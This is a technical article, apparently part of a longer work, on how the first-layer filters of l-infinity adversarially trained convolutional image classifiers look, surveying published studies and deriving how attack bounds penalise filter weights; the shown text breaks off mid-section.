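# First-layer filters of l-infinity-robust convolutional networks: how they look, why, and whether they cause robustness

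## Filters, l-infinity attacks and adversarial training

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mainly to classify images, whose layers slide small arrays of numbers, called filters, across a picture. Training sets these numbers. The first layer's filters act directly on pixels, so they can be viewed as small colour images. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make such a network misclassify it. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered in this way. The resulting networks have first-layer filters that look different from those of ordinarily trained networks. Explaining the difference requires knowing what a filter computes and how an attacker may change the pixels.

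### What a filter computes

A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Stored values run from 0 to 255, and most of the literature divides them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. A first-layer filter of size 3 by 3 has nine weights for each colour, 27 in all. At every position in the image the network multiplies these weights by the 27 pixel values underneath and sums the products. It then adds one further number, the bias, and applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns any negative result into zero:

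$$a(p) = \max\Bigl(0,\; b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u} w_c(u)\,x_c(p+u)\Bigr)$$

Here p is the position, c runs over the three colours, and u runs over the nine cells of the filter. The weights are w, the pixel values are x, and the bias is b. The weights are the same at every position, and the outputs form a new grid, called a channel, which the next layer takes as input.

Suppose the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, for all three colours. On a uniform patch the products cancel. Where a dark area meets a bright one to its right, the sum is large; where bright meets dark, it is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. The bias moves the point at which the output begins. With a bias of −0.5 the sum has to exceed 0.5 before anything gets through, so a very faint edge gives the same zero as no edge at all. (Many networks omit the bias and have a normalisation layer, placed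 between the convolution and the ReLU, do the shifting.)

A first-layer filter has three slices, one each for red, green and blue, so it can be displayed as a colour image once the weights are rescaled to make zero mid-grey. Deeper filters don't correspond to colour images. In a wide network whose middle layers produce 160 channels, a 3 by 3 filter that takes those channels as input has 160 slices and 1,440 weights, and each slice applies to the output of an earlier filter. One could still draw the slices in grey, but they would show patterns over other filters' outputs, and the meaning of those patterns would depend on all the earlier layers.

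"Filter" usually means the whole stack of slices that produces one channel, but Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, use it for a single 3 by 3 slice and call the stack a "filterbank".

The first layer of a standard network, one trained on unaltered images, is fairly predictable. According to Gavrikov and Keuper, Jason Yosinski and colleagues concluded in 2014 that early layers form much the same features, Gabor filters and colour blobs, whatever the task or dataset. A Gabor filter is a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its border, and it responds to edges and textures at one orientation and one scale. A colour blob is a soft patch of one colour against its opposite. The size of a filter limits how much of these patterns is visible. Networks for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs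 in 1,000 classes, often have 7 by 7 first-layer filters, with room for several stripes. Networks for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel images, mostly use 3 by 3 filters, which can hold only a crude edge.

### Adversarial examples and the two bounds

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) is a photograph that the network GoogLeNet misclassifies after a change of 0.007 per pixel value, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

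"Slightly" needs a definition, and two are in common use. Write δ for the list of changes to all the pixel values. The l-infinity bound limits the largest single change, while the l2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole list:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

The l-infinity constraint allows every point in a cube around the image, and the l2 constraint allows every point in a ball. Both use ε (epsilon) for the size of the region, but the values are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, the usual values are 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2.

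A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255, about 3% of the range, produces a change of Euclidean length √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the l2 bound of 0.5. Under that l2 bound, an attacker could change only about 254 values by 8/255, or all of them by 2.3/255. But the attacker could also change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the l-infinity limit, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other. The l-infinity bound favours small changes spread across the whole image, because leaving one pixel unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to any other.

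Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such faint changes matter. In the model, a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε of 8/255, the increase is about 96m. Larger images give the attacker more inputs to shift, while the bound on each input stays the same. Real networks are not linear, but ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is close enough to linear for the attack to work on them.

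### Finding the worst perturbation

An attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower each pixel value, and can find out from the input gradient. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, which is high when a network with weights θ gives a poor answer for image x with true label y. The input gradient ∇ₓL is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, with the weights held fixed. Some authors use the derivative of a class score instead. Backpropagation computes the input gradient, just as it computes the derivative with respect to the weights in ordinary training, where the image is held fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image, the input gradient has 3,072 entries, one per pixel value, so it too can be displayed as a picture.

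The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, adds ε · sgn(∇ₓL) to the image in one step, where sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the worst possible l-infinity perturbation. A pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. Under an l2 bound, the best attack on a linear loss instead moves each value in proportion to its gradient, so weakly relevant pixels hardly change.

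The loss is not linear, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several short ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\bigr)$$

The step size is α, S(x) is the set of allowed images around the original x, and Π is the projection back into that set. For l-infinity, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. (The attack is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the procedure from a random point inside the cube and, when training on CIFAR-10, took 7 steps of 2/255 within a bound of 8/255.

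PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many distinct points, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that there might be isolated, far worse perturbations that such attacks would rarely find.

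### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

S is now the set of allowed perturbations, and 𝔼 denotes the average over images and their labels. In practice, each training step first uses PGD to alter every image in the batch so as to raise the current network's loss. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered images, with the original labels. Because the weights have changed, PGD must compute new perturbations at the next step. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training.

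Danskin's theorem gives a theoretical reason to expect the alternation to work. It implies that, for smooth functions, the weight gradient computed at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the whole objective. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks with ReLUs are not smooth and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

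The strength of the attack used in training is critical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with every pixel value randomly raised or lowered by ε, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled it on 86.2% of test images. Random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum, so they are a poor substitute for changes chosen to add up. Training on fast-gradient-sign examples cut the error under that same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger ε, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step attack and had no resistance to PGD. They also found that PGD training requires more capacity than ordinary training. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class when trained with PGD.

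The basic method is still used, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes adversarial training as among the most effective defences. The main additions since 2017 are larger networks, a modified loss that balances performance on clean and attacked images, and millions of synthetic training images from diffusion models, a type of image generator.

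### Robust accuracy and its present level

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the bound. This is an upper estimate, because a better attack could lower it. Most papers therefore use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two variants of PGD, one that searches for the smallest successful change, and one that uses no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

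On an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, a standard CIFAR-10 network trained without adversarial training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at 8/255. With adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% in 2017 against 20 steps of PGD, and the same model later scored 44.04% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. The drop of under two points suggests that they were mostly right to trust PGD.

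The best robust accuracies on RobustBench are now much higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found that the best CIFAR-10 entry, a convolutional network, had 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, where the usual bound is 4/255, the best entry had 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. Both records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took adversarially trained networks and added an operation that suppresses small variations in their internal features. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% and the ImageNet record from 59.56%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

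Outside the leaderboard, Wang and colleagues reported a higher robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy, after training on more than a billion images from the web. Their network is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and has no stack of sliding filters. The best purely convolutional network in their comparison reached 59.4%.

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) use adversarial training and also add random noise to each image, then smooth it, before classification. They rank their best model second under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but this claim is hard to assess because randomness makes gradients unreliable and so can make an attack look weaker than it is. One of their smaller networks scored 67.24% under plain AutoAttack but 62.36% under a version designed for randomised defences. According to Huang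 and colleagues, RobustBench excludes defences that are random at test time because attacks tailored to them often succeed.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models trained against l-infinity attacks, Bunzel found the published accuracy of a standard network with exactly the same architecture. The robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate.

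Robust accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10 is also unrealistic. Bartoldson et al. (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, extrapolated from networks of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small trial, they estimated that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some images altered within the 8/255 bound no longer match their labels.

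## What robust first-layer filters look like when measured

Published descriptions of robust first-layer filters disagree. Some papers call the weights "localized" or "concentrated", others call the filters smooth, and one reports checkerboards. Part of the disagreement reflects real differences between the networks, which vary in training images, filter size and attack. The rest comes from loose vocabulary. "Sharp" can mean at least three things, and a filter can be sharp in one sense but not the others.

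### Three meanings of "sharp"

A concentrated filter has one or a few large weights, and the rest are near zero. A clean filter shows a pattern, such as an edge, without small random weights on top. A filter with strong fine detail has neighbouring weights that differ a lot, so it responds to fine texture in the image. Its opposite is a smooth filter, whose neighbouring weights are similar.

The natural measure of concentration is the share of weights near zero, for instance those smaller than 1% of the filter's largest weight. For speckle, researchers use total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights:

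$$TV(w) = \sum_{i,j} |w_{i+1,j} - w_{i,j}| + |w_{i,j+1} - w_{i,j}|$$

Here i and j are the row and column of a weight. Fine detail shows up in the frequency spectrum. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness alternates across an image, in cycles per pixel, and the spectrum gives the strength of a filter's response to a pattern of each frequency f:

$$|\hat{w}(f)| = \Bigl|\sum_{u} w(u)\, e^{-2\pi i\, f\cdot u}\Bigr|$$

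The pattern is a flat patch at frequency zero. At half a cycle per pixel in both directions, it is a checkerboard of single pixels, the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold.

Five small filters show that the measures can disagree. Each has a single colour slice and is scaled to a Euclidean length of 1, so differences in the measurements come from the filters' patterns and not their sizes. Before scaling, the edge filter has columns of −1, 0 and +1. The speckled edge is the same filter with every weight raised or lowered by 0.2.

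| 3 by 3 filter | Weights near zero | Total variation | Response to flat patch | Response to checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, in the centre | 89% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nine equal weights | 0% | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Vertical edge | 33% | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vertical edge with speckle | 0% | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Checkerboard | 0% | 8.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The single-weight filter is as concentrated as a filter can be. It copies one pixel, so it responds as strongly to the checkerboard as to the flat patch. Concentration therefore does not remove fine detail. The checkerboard filter has the most fine detail and no near-zero weights. The clean edge filter does not respond to the flat patch or the checkerboard. Its strongest response, 2.4, is to vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels.

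Total variation is the least reliable of these measures. Adding speckle to the edge filter raises it from 2.4 to 3.2, but the clean single-weight filter scores 4.0. Both speckle and crisp boundaries increase total variation, so it is most informative when comparing two filters with the same main pattern. It is also proportional to the size of the weights, so halving every weight halves it without changing the pattern.

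### Handwritten digits: concentrated weights

The earliest pictures come from Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained a maxout network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each unit in a maxout network computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Each first-layer filter had one weight for each of the 784 pixels, because the network was not convolutional. Half of the training loss came from clean images and half from images altered by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25. This is a quarter of the pixel range, but people can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or background. This network's weights after training were "significantly more localized and interpretable" than those of the standard network.

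This is limited evidence about convolutional filters, for two reasons. First, the pictured network's filters cover the whole image, so "localized" means that their large weights are concentrated in one part of it. A 3 by 3 filter is local by construction, so the word could at most describe concentration within its nine cells. Second, the network's error fell from 89.4% to 17.9% against the weak one-step attack used in training, which is not evidence that it resists PGD.

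A robust convolutional network trained with PGD on MNIST looked similar. Mądry and colleagues described it as having "significantly more concentrated weights", and only three of its 32 first-layer filters were non-zero.

Shen, Chen and Wang (2020), in *A Study on the Uncertainty of Convolutional Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, plotted the weights themselves for LeNet, an early network with two convolutional layers, again on MNIST. Their adversarial training alternated between clean and attacked images. Most first-layer weights moved towards zero, while a small part stayed the same or grew, which is concentration as defined above. They report that the effect was also common in LeNet's first layer on other datasets, but appeared only sometimes in its second. Although they are the strongest proponents of concentration as a sign of robustness, they warn that a strongly robust network may lack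 it altogether.

### CIFAR: 71 robust models and their twins

Gavrikov and Keuper did by far the largest survey, collecting 71 robust models from RobustBench's l-infinity leaderboards. The models cover 13 architectures, were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of image in 100 classes) or ImageNet, and contain about 616 million 3 by 3 slices. For each architecture, Gavrikov and Keuper also trained a standard twin, with no robustness method and no extra data. Their ImageNet twins performed poorly, so they replaced these with ready-made standard networks.

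Comparing millions of slices requires a compact description. Gavrikov and Keuper first discarded every slice in which no weight exceeded 1% of the largest in its layer, since such slices contribute almost nothing. They divided each remaining slice by its own largest weight, which removes differences of size. Principal component analysis then supplied nine basis patterns, ordered by how much of the variation between slices each one explains, and turned every slice into nine coefficients. For each pattern i, they compared how the coefficients were distributed in robust networks (P) and in standard ones (Q):

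$$D = \sum_i v_i \sum_x \bigl(P_i(x) - Q_i(x)\bigr)\,\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

This is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical. The weight v is the share of variation the pattern explains.

The divergence was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. The ImageNet models also had far fewer 3 by 3 slices (2 million on average, against 9 million), used a smaller ε and were less robust, with an average robust accuracy of 30.8% against 56.7% on CIFAR-10. Gavrikov and Keuper think these differences are a more likely explanation for the low ImageNet divergence than any intrinsic similarity between robust and standard ImageNet filters.

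More importantly, the three figures cover all layers, and the first layer contains only a tiny fraction of the slices. WideResNet-34-10, a common architecture on the leaderboard, has 16 first-layer filters and so 48 first-layer slices, out of millions in the network. Even if all 48 changed completely, the overall divergence would barely change.

Gavrikov and Keuper therefore also plotted the divergence by depth, with the first layer on its own. The divergence was low through most of the network and rose towards the end, but the first layer was a sharp exception. The exception vanished when they pooled the first layer with the second, and they concluded that it belongs to the first layer alone. The pooled result gives that conclusion limited support, because the second layer of a WideResNet-34-10 has 2,560 slices, enough to swamp the first layer's 48 even if the second layer had also changed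 a little.

Pictures of the filters are more informative. In a standard WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10, the first layer has the usual variety of edges and blobs. In a robust one, many of the filters compute a weighted sum of the three colour channels, as a 1 by 1 filter would. These filters have one large weight for each colour, all at the same position, and near-zero weights everywhere else. Gavrikov and Keuper found many of them in almost all the robust models, across architectures. They are extreme cases of concentration, and like the single weight in the table of examples, they leave fine detail intact.

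Their summary of the survey describes robust filters as "less sparse" and more diverse. Sparsity here means the share of slices in which all the weights are near zero, so a slice with one large weight and eight zeros does not count as sparse. The greater diversity is a finding about networks as a whole, and especially their last layers, where standard filters mostly resemble blurs and robust ones have richer structure. In the first layer, robust filters are less diverse than standard ones.

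They don't report the share of near-zero weights within first-layer filters, which would settle how concentrated the weights are. Anyone could compute it from the extracted filters, which they published as *CNN-Filter-DB-Robust* (2022), a 16.1 GB download.

The nearest thing to a published measurement concerns the largest weights. In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained two architectures on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity attacks of increasing strength, up to 12/255, and recorded the largest absolute weight in every 3 by 3 kernel. The highest first-layer value grew steadily with ε in ResNet-18, but not in the wider WideResNet-28-10. They interpret large values as a sign that the first two layers amplify perturbations. That interpretation is doubtful, because the most an l-infinity perturbation can change a weighted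 sum depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which can shrink even as one weight grows. The ResNet-18 result is compatible with concentration but doesn't establish it without data on the other weights.

Not every study of CIFAR-10 networks finds filters concentrated in a single large weight. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows the 3 by 3 filters of a ResNet becoming smoother after adversarial training, with neighbouring weights more often shown in the same colour. A filter with a single large weight is not smooth, so both descriptions can be right only if they apply to different filters or networks.

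Filters can also gain fine detail when adversarial training fails. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) follows a CIFAR-10 network with one convolutional layer of four filters, trained with the fast gradient sign method at ε of 10/255. Around the sixth pass through the data, the network underwent catastrophic overfitting, abruptly losing its resistance to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. The filter responsible had red and green slices that turned into a Laplace filter, which subtracts the surrounding pixels from the central one and so responds strongly to noise. Its weights grew considerably, while those of an ordinary filter in the same layer only shrank. A viewer looking for a filter sharpened by adversarial training might well pick the one that caused this failure.

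Smoothness is no guarantee either. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) compares residual networks that learn their spatial filters in the ordinary way with networks that keep the filters at random values and learn only how to combine channels. The learned filters were smooth, with most of their response at low frequencies. The random ones had more high-frequency content, yet the networks that used them were significantly more robust. Smoothing the random filters then made those networks more robust still, at no cost in clean accuracy. So smoothness may help when other things are equal, but it is a poor way to tell which of two networks is the robust one. (These were filters throughout the network, and none of the training was adversarial.)

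### ImageNet: larger filters

Stripes and speckle are much easier to see in the larger first-layer filters of ImageNet networks. Gavrikov and Keuper left these layers out because their method handles only 3 by 3 slices. They expected to observe something similar there but did not test it.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) make the most careful comparison of large filters in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They trained robust versions of AlexNet, whose first layer has 64 filters of 11 by 11, and of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, whose first-layer filters are 7 by 7. In all three networks, the robust first-layer filters looked smoother and less varied than the standard ones. Standard edge filters were often colourful and noisy, while many robust ones were plain black and white.

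To quantify this, they paired each standard AlexNet filter with the robust filter whose weights had the most similar rank order. This is sensible because total variation is most informative when the filters being compared have the same main pattern. In most pairs, the standard filter had the higher total variation. However, not all the matches were close. The rank correlation was 0.93 for one pair but only 0.36 for another, whose filters hardly share a pattern.

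They also reported the mean total variation of each network's convolutional layers:

| Architecture | Standard | Robust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 | −42% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 | −38% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 | +9% |

For ResNet-50 the mean rose, which contradicts the general statement that robust filters are smoother. A layer-by-layer plot partly resolves this, showing that ResNet-50's robust filters are smoother in the first layer and that the later layers account for the rise. Robust filters were therefore smoother in the first layer for all three architectures, but smoother across the whole network for only two. Numerical values are available only for the means.

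Chen and colleagues used an l2 bound of ε = 3, so their table can't be taken as evidence about l-infinity networks. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, that bound would allow a change of about 2/255 per value, but an l2 attacker puts most of the change where the gradient is largest, so the two kinds of training affect the weights differently. Chen and colleagues also mention no rescaling of the filters before measuring, so smaller weights could account for some of the fall.

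In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for l-infinity robustness, using the fast gradient sign method with an ε of 0.005, roughly a third of the usual 4/255. The first-layer filters had much the same patterns as those in standard networks, but smaller weights. Itazuri and colleagues took this to mean that the filters had become insensitive to weak edges and textures.

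That inference has a gap because both of their networks apply batch normalisation, which divides each filter's output by its typical spread. Halving every weight in a filter also halves the spread of its output, so the division restores the original signal. Small weights in such a layer therefore do not by themselves make the network less sensitive. Large weights do not by themselves make it more sensitive either, which weakens any conclusion from the growing weights in Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-18. A change in the proportions between a filter's weights would matter, as would a change in the proportion between the filter's output and the bias added after normalisation.

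Itazuri and colleagues also noticed that some of the robust filters had a grid-like or checkerboard pattern. The pattern looked similar in ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101 but different in AlexNet, so they suspected that it depends on the architecture. A checkerboard is made of fine detail, so this observation is hard to reconcile with the idea that robust filters are always smooth. However, the evidence is pictures from networks trained against a mild, one-step attack, and l-infinity training with PGD might not produce the pattern.

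*EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software toolkit for training and inspecting robust networks, has the most recent picture of large filters. It shows the 7 by 7 filters of a standard ResNet-50 beside those of an adversarially trained one, where the edges and colours of the standard filters are "largely suppressed". The caption does not give the norm of the attack. Mao and colleagues suggest that the robust network attends more to object shape and image structure. The filters alone can't show this, because a 7 by 7 window is far too small to contain the shape of most objects in a photograph, so any preference for shape must arise in later layers.

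No one appears to have published numerical measurements of large first-layer filters from l-infinity-trained networks, such as their total variation, frequency spectrum or share of near-zero weights. The measurements available for filters of this size come from l2-trained networks. The evidence for l-infinity training consists of pictures of the filters, some of which show checkerboard patterns.

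### What can mislead the eye

Most of these observations come from people looking at filters drawn as small coloured squares, and how a program draws the squares affects what people see. Weights have no natural brightness, so the program has to rescale them to fit the screen's range. If it rescales each filter separately, a filter with weights around 0.001 looks as vivid as one with weights around 0.5. The shrinkage that Itazuri and colleagues describe is therefore visible only if all the filters share one scale. But with a shared scale, a few filters with large weights can make the others look uniformly grey and hide their patterns.

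Unused filters can distort both images and averages of a layer's filters. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 29 of them in its first layer. When each filter is scaled to its own range for display, a near-zero filter's tiny remaining weights become visible and usually look like speckle. A viewer could conclude that robust filters are noisy, even though the network doesn't use the noisy ones. Near-zero filters also lower a layer's mean total variation if the filters aren't rescaled, and can raise it if they are. Gavrikov and Keuper removed them before comparing patterns for similar reasons.

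The small size of 3 by 3 filters also makes smoothness hard to judge. Each slice has only 12 pairs of neighbours, and two or three weights of similar colour can look like a smooth gradient by chance. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* acknowledges that the pictures in its CIFAR-10 comparison may be unclear because the filters are so small, and refers to a second network with 5 by 5 filters.

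Weight decay, a routine part of ordinary training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training starts from random weights, and without weight decay, any part of a filter that doesn't affect the loss would keep its random starting values. Given enough steps, weight decay therefore gradually removes speckle from standard networks too. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) reports that standard training on ImageNet gave ConvMixer, a convolutional network with 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 first-layer filters, edge filters and colour blobs, but also some filters that looked like pure noise. The paper suggests more regularisation, longer training or more data as remedies, none of which requires adversarial training.

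A fair comparison should therefore give the standard and the robust network the same weight decay and the same amount of training, and published comparisons often don't. Sridhar and colleagues trained their standard networks for 50 passes through the data and their robust ones for 200, with different batch sizes. They kept the best version of each, which for ResNet-18 came from pass 19 in standard training and pass 76 in adversarial training. Their standard ResNet-18 reached 85.58% clean accuracy, while the same architecture trained against attacks of 1/255 reached 88.25%. Since robust training normally lowers clean accuracy, the standard network had probably not finished learning. The comparison among their robust networks is sounder because those all had the same schedule. Chen and colleagues took their standard networks from a public library and trained only the robust ones themselves.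 Gavrikov and Keuper's standard counterparts were trained without the extra data that some of the robust models had. There is no specific reason to think that the visible difference in any of these studies is an artefact, but the studies don't show that the attack caused all of it.

### Who found what

The evidence favors describing small filters as concentrated after l-infinity training and large filters as smooth after l2 training. Most results that fit neither description come from one-step attacks.

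| Source | Data, network and first-layer filters | Attack in training | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST; maxout network, not convolutional | l-infinity, one step, ε 0.25 | More localised weights (pictures) |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST; small convolutional network | l-infinity, PGD | More concentrated weights; most filters unused (pictures) |
| Shen and colleagues | MNIST; LeNet | Clean and attacked images in turn | Most weights shrink, a few stay or grow (distribution of weights) |
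| Gavrikov and Keuper | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100; several architectures, 3 by 3 | l-infinity, various methods | First layer differs strongly from standard; many filters only sum colours (divergence, pictures) |
| Sridhar and colleagues | CIFAR-10; ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, 3 by 3 | l-infinity, PGD, ε up to 12/255 | Largest weights grow with ε in ResNet-18 only (measured) |
| *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* | CIFAR-10; ResNet, 3 by 3 | Adversarial training | Smoother filters (pictures) |
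| *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* | CIFAR-10; one convolutional layer, four filters | l-infinity, one step, ε 10/255 | One large, noise-sensitive filter as robustness collapses (pictures) |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageNet; AlexNet, 11 by 11; GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, 7 by 7 | l2, PGD, ε 3 | Smoother, less colourful filters (total variation, pictures) |
| Itazuri and colleagues | ImageNet; AlexNet, 11 by 11; ResNet-50, 7 by 7 | l-infinity, one step, ε 0.005 | Similar patterns with smaller weights; some checkerboards (pictures) |
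| Mao and colleagues | ImageNet; ResNet-50, 7 by 7 | Adversarial training | Edges and colours largely suppressed (pictures) |

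## How the l-infinity bound penalises the weights of a filter

How much an l-infinity attack can change a filter's output depends on both the overall size of the filter's weights and how they are distributed. Adversarial training may therefore favour some weight patterns over others, which is the simplest available explanation for how robust first layers look. The calculation is exact for a single filter. Several quite different kinds of filter keep this change small, which helps explain why published descriptions of robust filters disagree.

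### The largest change to a weighted sum

Write wᵢ for a filter's weights and xᵢ for the pixel values under them. If an attacker adds δᵢ to each pixel value, the filter's weighted sum changes by the total of wᵢδᵢ. The l-infinity bound limits each δᵢ separately, so the worst attack gives every one the full size ε and the sign of its weight. Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and adding up the contributions gives

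$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i w_i\delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

The sum of the absolute weights is called the L1 norm.

Under an l2 bound, the pixels share one budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the total of wᵢδᵢ can't exceed the Euclidean length of w times that of δ. The two are equal when δ is proportional to w, so the largest change is

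$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \sum_i w_i\delta_i = \varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_2$$

Both results follow from the same rule. Each norm used to measure a perturbation has a matching norm for the weights, called the dual norm, and the largest possible change in the filter's output is ε times the dual norm of the weights. The rule also covers l1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes. An l1 attacker does best by changing only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is that absolute weight.

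A filter with one weight of 1 and 26 weights of 0 has a Euclidean length of 1, and so does a filter with 27 equal weights of 1/√27, or about 0.19.

| Attack limits | Dual norm of the weights | Single weight | Evenly spread weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change (l-infinity) | Sum of absolute weights | 1 × ε | 5.2 × ε |
| Euclidean length of the change (l2) | Euclidean length | 1 × ε | 1 × ε |
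| Total of all pixel changes (l1) | Largest absolute weight | 1 × ε | 0.19 × ε |

At the usual l-infinity bound of 8/255, an attacker can change the output of the single-weight filter by up to 0.031 and the output of the evenly spread filter by up to 0.163. An l2 attacker can change the two outputs by equal amounts.

These figures describe the filter at one position in the image. An l-infinity attacker can often reach the maximum at every position at once. For the evenly spread filter, raising every pixel by ε achieves this. For a vertical edge filter, a repeating pattern of two brighter columns followed by two darker ones moves the output by the full amount everywhere, up at half the positions and down at the other half. An l2 attacker has to divide the budget among the positions.

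### Comparing the signal with the attack

The L1 norm can't be the whole story, because the filter with the smallest L1 norm is all zeros and detects nothing. A useful filter has to respond to the image by more than an attack can take away. The relevant quantity is therefore a signal-to-attack ratio, the filter's response to a patch divided by the largest change an attack can cause:

$$R = \frac{\bigl|\sum_i w_i x_i\bigr|}{\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|}$$

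An attacker can weaken the response but can't cancel it when R is above 1, and can erase it or reverse its sign when R is below 1. Doubling every weight leaves R unchanged, so R depends on the filter's pattern, not its scale.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, to calculate the distance from a patch to the nearest point where a weighted sum plus its bias is zero. The distance is the absolute value of that total at the patch, divided by the dual norm of the weights. With no bias, the ratio R is this distance in units of ε.

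Four filters illustrate the range at 8/255. All have a single colour slice.

| Filter and patch | Response | Largest change by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, on a pixel of brightness 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 16 |
| Nine weights of 1/9, on a patch of brightness 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.031 | 16 |
| 3 by 3 edge filter (columns −1, 0, +1), on a step from 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.188 | 8 |
| 4 by 4 checkerboard of +1 and −1, on a patch alternating by 0.02 above and below its mean | 0.32 | 0.502 | 0.6 |

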